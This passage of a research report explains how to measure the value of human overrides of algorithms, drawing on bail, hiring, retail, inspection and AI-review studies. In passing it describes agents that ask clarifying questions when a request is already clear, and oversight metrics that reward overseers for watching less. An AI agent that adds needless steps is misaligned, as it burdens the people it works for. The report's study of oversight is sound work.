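Without assumptions, the records can give only a range, or *bounds*. The ten strict overrides could be worth anything from −10, if none of those defendants would have offended, to +10, if all of them would have. The judge's total therefore lies between −8 and +12.

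Strict overrides also affect the next model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender or court publishes a model, observes outcomes only for people who score above a threshold, and then fits a new model to those outcomes. If loan officers keep declining one kind of applicant, the new model's training data will contain little evidence about whether they were right.

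### Comparing 62 judges with an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for the roughly 16% with the highest arrest score. Judges released 54% of those defendants anyway. They also detained 12% of the much larger group the algorithm recommended releasing, so slightly more than half of all overrides were detentions, which hide the outcome.

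A judge may override because she ranks defendants differently from the algorithm, or because she agrees with the ranking but wants to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored lowest. A judge who keeps the algorithm's ranking and is simply stricter will then perform as well as the algorithm.

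For judge $j$, the measure is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who committed misconduct, meaning that they missed court or the police arrested them again. $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so under the algorithm at the same release rate. A positive number means that the judge did worse, so the sign is the reverse of value added. In the example above, the judge's rate is 11 out of 80 and the algorithm's is 8 out of 80, a difference of 3.75 percentage points.

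Court records contain $M_j$. Estimating $M_{s(j)}$ took several steps.

1. The court ran day and night with judges on a rota, so defendants who arrived in similar shifts got whichever judge was on duty. This near-random assignment gave every judge about the same mix of defendants. If one judge had released everyone below a certain score, her cases would show how that whole group behaves, including the kind of people her colleagues detained.
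2. Not every group had such a judge, so the researchers extrapolated. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80%, 90% and 95% have misconduct rates of 10%, 11% and 11.5%, the line reaches 12% at 100%. In the real data, it reached 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.
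3. They repeated this for a series of scores. The results form a curve of the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%. A judge whose own rate lies above the curve did worse than the algorithm.
4. Some judges had heard only a few hundred cases or fewer, and could have landed above or below the curve by luck. The researchers adjusted for this when they estimated how many judges were really better or worse.

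On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. These figures come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* includes the 90% and 10% figures and the finding that most judges were no better than random, but leaves out the 2.4 points.

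The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The 90% estimate has a standard error of only 6 points.

Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The extrapolation puts the rate for all defendants at 14.7%. The researchers conclude that the city could have had a lower misconduct rate per released defendant by releasing everyone. But the number who committed misconduct would have risen, from about 13 per 100 defendants to nearly 15. The difference between 15.9% and 14.7% could also be due to chance.

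### How far to trust the extrapolation

The method's weakest point is the line, because nobody observes outcomes at its end. Angelova and colleagues therefore tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge for each group of defendants, and assumed the best or worst outcome for everyone that judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Nearly all the study's precision comes from the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges near-randomly. When the researchers ignored that assignment and assumed the best or worst outcome for every detained defendant, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

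The method also assumes that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allowed them no other aim, but they may have had others, such as avoiding blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges about to face re-election were more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Judges might also care more about new crimes than about missed court dates, but weighting each kind of misconduct by its social cost hardly changed the result, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

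Luck can't explain the differences between judges either. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the earlier record predicted the later one. If a judge's earlier cases predicted performance 1 point below the algorithm's, the judge's later performance was about 0.7 points below it.

### What the better judges did differently

To learn what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They defined high skill broadly, including every judge unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5. To produce the overall increase of 2.4 points, the high-skill group must have handled about a fifth of the cases, so it was probably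 larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm.

The judges' backgrounds explained little of the difference in skill. High-skill judges had similar experience, politics and legal training to the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and with eight independent tests there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

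Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained one model per group to imitate its decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models' decisions had almost identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than the model trained on their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Whatever else influenced the judges seems to have improved the high-skill group's decisions and worsened the low-skill group's.

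The researchers could see much of what the judges relied on, because judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts predicted little about misconduct. They were easier on defendants with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as posing a threat to a witness. After a hearing for someone who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

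In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race. Finances matter because a judge who sets cash bail has to guess what the defendant can pay. Low-skill judges set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, and their decisions were particularly poor when they did. The study counts defendants who can't pay as detained, so some apparent mistakes about risk may be mistakes about what defendants could afford.

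### A trial that hid the score from the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published their analysis in *PNAS* in September 2025. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for one or the other. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim.

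They counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who went on to commit a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed directly, but the trial can still measure exactly how much showing the score changed how often it happened. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

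| Per 100 defendants | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 30 | +5 |

Nobody knows how many of the 25 or the 30 would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But because a coin toss decided who went into each group, both groups should contain the same number of such people. If three fewer of them got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, three more must have got cash bail. In symbols,

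$$FP_1 - FP_0 = TN_0 - TN_1,$$

where $FP$ is the share of defendants who got cash bail unnecessarily, $TN$ is the share who got a signature bond and committed no new crime, and the subscript is 1 if the judge saw the score and 0 if not. In this example, showing the score prevented two mistakes of one kind and caused three of the other, so it did slightly more harm than good.

In the real trial, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. The judge's decisions went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. The judge paid some attention to the score, agreeing with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the score was visible, but seeing it did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

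All this concerns whether the score helped the judge. To value the overrides, the researchers also needed to know how well the score would have done alone. They could only calculate bounds, because the judge made every decision in the trial.

These bounds were more useful than the 0% to 98% in the other bail study, partly because the PSA was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. Most overrides were therefore lenient, and the court could see what those defendants did next. Outcomes were unknown only for strict overrides. The trial also reduced this uncertainty by providing data on similar defendants both with the score shown to the judge and with it hidden. In general, it is easier to evaluate an algorithm that is stricter than its users than one that is more lenient.

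The score alone would have required unnecessary cash bail from substantially more people than the judge did. The number of people it would have released who then committed a new crime was not significantly different. Which system is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, including when the two are equally bad, the data don't show which system is better. The score was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

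Researchers can use the same data to evaluate an algorithm that was not part of the trial, if they can run it on the stored inputs. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an open-weight language model that is now several generations old. Llama 3 would also have required far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

### How both results can be true

One study found that nearly all judges did worse than an algorithm, and the other found that an algorithm did worse than a judge. This may be partly because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants, at the release rate each judge chose. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations, which also depend on where someone set the threshold between release and bail.

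The same judge can win one of these comparisons and lose the other. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released. The algorithm ranks them fairly well, but its designers set a strict threshold.

| Decision-maker | Released | Released and offended | Detained needlessly | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 50 | 4 | 34 | 38 |
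| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The judge's overrides prevent 14 mistakes compared with following the current recommendations. But the court could prevent 18 by moving the threshold and following the algorithm. An organisation that finds this pattern should adjust the threshold first, then check whether overrides still help.

This may not be what happened in Wisconsin. A strict algorithm with a good ranking should at least release fewer people who go on to offend, but the trial found no significant reduction. The PSA's ranking may have been weak as well, or the bounds may have been too wide to show the benefit.

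The algorithms also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The decisions differed too, since the mid-Atlantic study compared release with detention and the Wisconsin trial compared a signature bond with cash bail. The Wisconsin trial compared one judge's decisions with and without the score, while the other study covered 62 judges. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a result for one judge is weak evidence about the rest.

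Earlier research's conclusions depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about judges' aims. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, trained their own algorithm on bail cases and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's was clearly an improvement where the judges made systematic mistakes, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better or worse depended on how one weighs crime against detention. Rambachan also estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it is consistent with the 90% in the other city.

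### Exceptions in hiring

Hiring data have the same gap as bail data, because an employer sees job performance only for the workers it hires. Hoffman and colleagues studied managers who overrode a job test's recommendations, and avoided this problem by comparing managers instead of applicants.

Suppose two managers with similar applicants each hire ten people. The first makes one exception to the hiring test, and her hires stay 120 days on average. The second makes five exceptions, and his hires stay 100 days on average. His hires worked 200 fewer days in total, or 50 fewer for each of his four extra exceptions. This comparison doesn't require knowing how long the people he passed over would have stayed, because it uses the first manager's hires in their place.

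The comparison is less reliable if the managers work under different conditions. In the bail study, the rota gave the judges similar defendants, but conditions may differ between hiring sites even when their applicants have similar scores. An unpleasant supervisor, for example, might drive a site's best applicants to other employers, forcing the manager to make exceptions, and also cause its workers to leave sooner. The manager's exceptions would then look worse than they were. The hiring study is good evidence that managers' exceptions did not improve hiring on average, but weaker evidence of how much harm each one did.

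### Choosing a method

| Method | Data required | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate only overrides with visible outcomes | Recommendations, decisions and outcomes | None about hidden cases | Value of lenient overrides only |
| Best- and worst-case bounds | The same | None about hidden cases | A range for all overrides, often wide |
| Fill gaps from similar cases | The same, plus everything relevant that people knew | No private information, and people sometimes accept every kind of case | A single estimate for all overrides |
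| Extrapolate across people | Many decision-makers, some of whom accept nearly everyone | Near-random assignment, a reliable trend and a known aim | Average effect at equal acceptance rates, and how much people vary |
| Randomise who sees the recommendation | A trial that stores every recommendation | The display affects outcomes only through the decision, and cases don't influence each other | Exact effect of showing it, and bounds on the value of overrides |
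| Compare people who make many and few exceptions | Several decision-makers with similar cases | Nothing else explains their different results | Whether more exceptions go with better or worse results |
| Ask experts what would have happened | Detailed files on the hidden cases | The experts guess well | A provisional estimate |

Missing outcomes can be estimated from similar cases, which gives a single number from ordinary records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for getting exact answers this way. Among cases with the same recorded data, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance. If people know more than the data contain, the paper offers only bounds. This is a serious problem for measuring overrides, because the usual argument for allowing them is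 that people have private information.

Expert guesses may be the best option when outcomes are missing for whole classes of people. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses for the others. An organisation that does the same should report the two results separately. It should also hide the original decision from the experts, who may otherwise defer to it. Even then, the experts may share the decision-maker's prejudices.

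Bounds are a sensible place to start, since they require only the log and sometimes show whether the overrides added or subtracted value. Suppose loan officers approved 250 loans that the model would have declined, and the bank made £400,000 on them. The officers also declined 50 loans that the model would have approved, each of which could have earned at most £1,000 or lost at most £10,000. In the worst case, each of those 50 loans would have earned £1,000, so declining them cost the bank £50,000 and the overrides as a whole added at least £350,000. If the officers had instead declined 250 loans and approved 50, the bounds would probably have been too wide to show whether the overrides added value.

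When the bounds include zero, the bank needs better data. It could randomise the power to override, which requires fewer assumptions but means that officers can't override some recommendations. Assigning applications to loan officers at random is easier and lets every officer keep that power. The bank can check the random assignment by comparing the model's scores for each officer's applicants. It will still need a fair number of officers, preferably including a few who approve almost everyone, because the closer the most lenient officer comes to approving every application, the less the bank has to extrapolate.

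## Experiments that randomise the power to override

A shop that charges £40 for a pair of shoes never learns how many it would have sold at £50. When the decision changes the outcome like this, the most direct way to value overrides is to randomise when people can make them.

| What chance decides | What the comparison measures | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Which people may override | The effect of giving people the power, including any change in how hard they work | Too few people, or a lighter workload for those who keep the power |
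| Which cases are open to override | The effect of opening those cases | People concentrate on the open cases, and cases nobody would have changed dilute the effect |
| Which proposed overrides take effect | The value of the overrides themselves | People take less care when the organisation may ignore them |

The Wisconsin bail trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation and always left the judge free to reject it, so it did none of these.

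### Randomising who may override

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine retailer into three groups. An AI system decided how to restock the machines. One group could not override it, another could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Capped overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers chose better products to override.

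Whether the free overrides added value depends on the cost of holding stock. Suppose a retailer sells £100 million of goods a year at a 30% margin, and holds £10 million of stock at an annual cost of 25%. Free overrides would save it about £49,000 a year in holding costs but cost it £357,000 in margin. Capped overrides would save about £32,000 without losing any margin.

Because this design randomises people, it also captures changes in their effort. A worker who can't override has little reason to look for the system's mistakes. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Athey, Bryan and Gans, shows that an organisation that wants people to investigate their choices is more likely to give them authority, even when an AI's choices would fit its aims better.

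*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial at a Peruvian environmental agency that had about 1,400 cases to distribute among its legal analysts. An algorithm chose the cases for 56 analysts, and managers chose them for the other 39. The managers' group finished 40% of its cases on time, about 5 percentage points more than the algorithm's group, apparently because managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not.

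But the managers had fewer analysts to think about than usual, so they may have matched cases to people more carefully than they would with a full team. The agency also cancelled some lists of cases after the random draw, leaving 39 of the managers' 46 lists and 56 of the algorithm's 58. Even without these problems, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The trial compared managers alone with an algorithm alone, so it doesn't show what would happen if managers could override the algorithm's lists.

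Human authority can also matter to the people who receive a decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a European savings bank, customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. It also made customers more likely to follow the advice, a benefit that would be missed by comparing only advice quality.

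Another 2025 field experiment varied the information available to loan evaluators and whether they saw the algorithm's reasoning. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, evaluators working with the algorithm did better in all four conditions than evaluators alone or the algorithm alone. They added the most value when they noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and used them to reject flawed recommendations.

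### Two experiments with car parts

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. A tool recommended removing underperforming products from particular stores, but the merchants who chose the stock overrode more than half of its recommendations. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains that the retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months.

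The overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of products were mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

The likely explanation is that merchants have information that the tool lacks. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but merchants talk to suppliers, who also sell to the dealerships that repair cars under warranty. The suppliers therefore learn about demand for a part before the retailer does.

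Randomising by store also helps to account for shelf space. A slow-selling part that a merchant keeps may displace something that would sell better. Comparing whole stores can count these lost sales as well as the part's own sales, while comparing individual parts within a store would miss some of the lost sales.

A later experiment found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the earlier result for one type of product was luck. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), letting merchants at a car-parts chain change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The article's *Web Appendix*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The gain per product was again largest for growth-stage products, though these were only 3% of the products. The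 fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the net gain, and the merchants' changes reduced profit for some low-margin products.

The appendix also contains the numbers needed to estimate $b$, the fraction of each adjustment worth keeping. The estimate is about 0.87, and adjustments reduce squared error when $b$ is above 0.5, so it clears the threshold by a wide margin.

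The two overall results have opposite signs, but both can be right because the studies tested different kinds of override. In the 2020 study, merchants overruled the decision to drop a product. In the 2025 study, they changed a forecast, and the algorithm then worked out how much to stock. This may have let the chain use merchants' knowledge of demand without relying on their judgement about stock. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

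### Blocking managers' prices at Zalando

At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can override it with a lower price, but they have to propose the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which managers proposed prices as usual and the company blocked a random selection of those proposals. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

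| | Pilot | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides covered | The half with the worst predictions | All |
| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on sales | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The effects for the whole range are for products with an override. The 237% figure is probably so large because the base was small. At the managers' prices, half of the pilot's products made a profit and the other half made a loss.

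To limit the commercial risk, the pilot included only overrides that Zalando expected to do badly. The company predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, then ranked overrides by the difference. If Zalando had run only the pilot, it might have concluded that it should block every override. In the larger experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse-ranked half appeared to increase profit, but the effect was not statistically significant.

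Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers sometimes cut prices because they expect too much stock to be left over, and a short trial may include the lower margin but miss the savings from having less stock to clear later.

### Spillover between cases

If Zalando blocks the discount on one pair of boots, a customer may buy a similar pair that is still on sale. The experiment then records a lost sale in one group and an extra sale in the other, which exaggerates the effect of blocking. To reduce this problem, Huelden and colleagues sorted similar products into clusters and randomised whole clusters.

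The algorithm caused another spillover. In the larger experiment, blocking managers' discounts slightly lowered the average price across the whole range. The researchers believe that the algorithm made up for the blocked discounts by cutting other prices. An override can therefore change the recommendations for cases that nobody overrides.

*Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with stock. If a company randomises by product, the policy for one product can affect others that share the same limited capacity. The company could instead switch all products back and forth between two policies, but stock left over from one period affects the next. Randomising whole stores or warehouses reduces the first problem, and leaving a gap between periods reduces the second. Both solutions leave less data to compare.

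### An inspection trial that left the power in place

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) studied restaurant inspections in a city that a 2019 draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, identifies as Boston. Inspectors first listed the restaurants they planned to visit. The city added restaurants that two algorithms had ranked highly, shuffled the list, and asked inspectors to work through it in order.

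Inspectors often did not visit the restaurants that the algorithms had picked. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a working paper, reports that inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked, but less than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked. Among the restaurants they visited, their own picks averaged 6.8 violation points, and the algorithms' picks averaged about 5 more. Inspectors said they had been trying to save travel time, but an algorithm's pick was often closer than the restaurant they visited next.

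This is good evidence that the algorithms found restaurants with more violations, but weaker evidence that the overrides did harm. The experiment randomised the order of the list, but inspectors chose which restaurants to visit, so nobody knows how many violations there were at the ones they skipped. If inspectors skipped places they knew to be clean, their overrides were better than they appear from these numbers. The city could have found out by making a random selection of the visits compulsory.

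### How many overrides a trial needs

Suppose a company lets people propose overrides and uses a coin toss to decide which take effect. About 80% of these cases turn out well, and the company wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between the overrides it follows and those it ignores. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each group needs

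$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2\times 7.84\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

overrides, where $p$ is the success rate and $d$ the difference. If people override 5% of recommendations, the company needs about 40,000 decisions to collect 2,000 overrides.

Randomising which cases are open to override takes far more data. In 95% of cases, nobody would have changed the recommendation, so a difference of 5 points on the overridden cases shrinks to 0.25 points overall. If the other cases also succeed about 80% of the time, the trial needs about 800,000 decisions. Zalando's larger experiment shows this dilution. Blocking overrides greatly reduced revenue on the products that had them, but these were only about 7% of the range, and there was no significant effect on total revenue.

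Randomising people also increases the number of overrides needed, because the outcomes of one person's overrides tend to be correlated. If each person makes $m$ overrides and the correlation is $\rho$, the number needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 50 overrides each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The company would then need 6,900 overrides, which means 138 people making 138,000 decisions in total.

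Tossing a coin to decide whether each override takes effect is statistically efficient, but it may discourage careful work. People have less reason to spend 20 minutes researching an override if the company will ignore half of them. Effort can depend on how a system works. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. Zalando avoided the problem in its pilot by not telling the category managers about the experiment. That may be acceptable for two weeks of clothing prices, but managers who find out may trust the company less.

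A more open approach is to tell people that the company will ignore a random 10% of their overrides. The trial then needs about 5,600 overrides instead of 2,000, but it blocks only about 560 of them instead of 1,000. If overrides raise the success rate by 5 percentage points, blocking them loses about 28 good outcomes instead of 50.

### What changes with repeated use

Over months of using a system, people may learn which recommendations to doubt, come to accept everything, or start ignoring alerts. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. In July 2026, they recommended measuring four effects separately. The following example uses invented results from the eighth week of a trial.

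| Staff in week 8 | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Got it for the first time this week | 86% |
| Have had it since week 1 | 83% |
| Had it for seven weeks, then lost it | 77% |

The *immediate effect* of the tool is +6 points, the difference between new users and people who never had it. The *habituation effect* is −3, the difference between experienced and new users. They add up to the *global effect* of +3, which is what most trials try to measure. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. Here it is −3, which suggests that using the tool made people worse at working without it.

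Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the tool and some never do, while others start or stop using it at staggered times. A trial with eight periods has 16 different schedules, so it needs at least 16 people and preferably many more. If people are scarce and only the global effect matters, giving the tool to a random half of them for the whole trial is more efficient.

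Many trials instead randomise each decision separately, which can give the wrong answer when people adapt. Suppose assistance adds 6 points at first, but the benefit falls steadily with exposure, to −2 points for people who have had help on every case. In a trial that provides help on a random half of cases, people get half that exposure, so the measured effect is about +2. The organisation would then introduce the tool everywhere and find that it does harm.

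These recommendations concern access to an algorithm's advice, but an organisation can randomise the power to override on the same schedule. People who are new to the power may override too often at first and then learn from the results. People who lose it may stop looking for errors and override less well when they get it back. A trial of only a few weeks could miss both effects.

### When randomising is unacceptable

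A hospital should not randomise whether a nurse can stop a dose that looks dangerous. The law may also rule out such a trial. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, so a company would struggle to justify secretly ignoring their overrides.

An organisation that is about to give more people the power to override can do so in stages. With 40 teams, it might add five randomly chosen teams each month and compare those that have the power with those still waiting. Comparing teams within the same month avoids confusing the effect of overrides with changes in the season or the model, as a before-and-after comparison would. The comparison ends once every team has the power, so a faster rollout leaves less time to observe the effects of experience. Staggering is wrong if waiting teams would have to carry out recommendations they believe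 are dangerous.

In that case, the organisation can run the AI silently before introducing it. The system stores a recommendation for every case but shows it to nobody, and people decide as usual. The organisation can then see how often people disagree with the AI and, where outcomes are available, who was right. It can also learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong before anyone relies on it. A silent run doesn't measure overrides, because people may decide differently once they see a recommendation.

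Once the AI is in use, the organisation can let everyone keep the power to override and send a random half of non-urgent overrides to a second reviewer, who may restore the AI's recommendation. Comparing the two halves shows whether the review improves results. This doesn't measure the value of all the overrides, since the reviewer will let many of them stand, but the organisation never has to carry out a recommendation that both people think is wrong.

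## Measuring overrides of generated text and agent actions

Overrides are harder to value when an AI system writes text or code, or works as an *agent*, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision. Evaluators can check a sales forecast against actual sales, but nobody publishes the correct version of a report, and a blocked action has no result. Overrides of these systems also take more forms.

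| Form | Example | What the log should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A doctor corrects a drug name in an AI-drafted note | Both full texts |
| Refusal | A programmer rejects a proposed change to some code | The rejected version and whatever replaced it |
| Interruption | An overseer stops an agent that is about to delete files | The next action and the state of the system at that moment |
| Reversal | A manager cancels an order that an agent has placed | The action, the reversal and the time between them |

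Edits to AI-generated text are common in medicine. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried AI-drafted ward notes in a simulation expected to review, edit and approve every one. The number of words they change would be a poor measure of the value of their edits. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and could save or endanger a patient, while rewriting the opening paragraph might make no difference. An edited note can contain both a correction and a new mistake, so it is better to count each factual change as a separate override.

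### How the error rate decides whether review helps

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Whether the review helps depends on what share of the outputs are wrong.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Corrections per 1,000 | Missed errors | Harmful overrides | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40 | +80 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 31 | 46 | 0 |
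| 1% | 6 | 4 | about 50 | about −44 |

The break-even rule from the first worked example, with $w$ = 0.60 and $r$ = 0.05, puts the threshold at an error rate of

$$e = \frac{r}{w+r} = \frac{0.05}{0.65} \approx 7.7\%,$$

assuming that both kinds of mistake cost the same.

The arithmetic is more complicated for text and code. A reviewer who replaces a good paragraph with an equally good one only wastes time, and a reviewer who notices an error may fail to fix it. If only 80% of repairs work, the 120 corrections in the first row fall to 96, and the break-even error rate rises to about 9.4%.

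An organisation therefore needs to know how often the AI makes errors, how often reviewers catch them and how often reviewers wrongly reject good output. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI-generated content, so assuming these rates would be unwise.

### Checking what reviewers accepted

A log of rejected outputs isn't enough to calculate the catch rate, because it leaves out the errors the reviewer missed. In the first row of the table, 120 of the reviewer's 160 rejections were right, but the log would be the same whether the reviewer had missed 80 errors or 300.

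The solution is to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. In the first row, the reviewer accepted 840 outputs. If an auditor checks 84 of them and finds eight errors, the estimate for all 840 is 80 missed errors, which gives the correct catch rate of 60%. But with a sample this small, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 133, so the catch rate could be between 47% and 82%.

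Rare errors require much larger samples. In the last row, about one in 236 accepted outputs is wrong. If an auditor checks 300 accepted outputs and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. An auditor can find more errors by checking a larger share of the risky outputs, such as long reports or irreversible actions. The estimated error rate then has to weight each group by its share of all accepted outputs.

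The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit random samples from medical AI products after they reach the market. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends documenting why clinicians accept the AI's advice as well as why they reject it.

Some measures of oversight reward people for looking away. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask a clarifying question when the request is already clear. They scored the burden on a simulated overseer as

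$$B = \frac{W+2I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $W$ the number the overseer watched and $I$ the number of interventions. Mistakes on unwatched tasks cost nothing. An overseer who watches 200 of 1,000 tasks and intervenes 20 times has a burden of 0.24. Watching 100 and intervening ten times would halve the burden without any improvement in the agent. Zavattari and colleagues also counted the failures across all the tasks, and any organisation that tracks how often people intervene needs a similar count.

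### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that an organisation places among ordinary outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to executives who rely on human review. The organisation should also include outputs it knows are good, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

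Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors and reject 10 of 200 known good outputs, which gives the 60% and 5% from the earlier example. Allowing for the margin of error, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, and the true rate of wrongful rejection from about 2% to 8%. The break-even error rate would be about 3% if the true rates were 74% and 2%, and about 15% if they were 46% and 8%.

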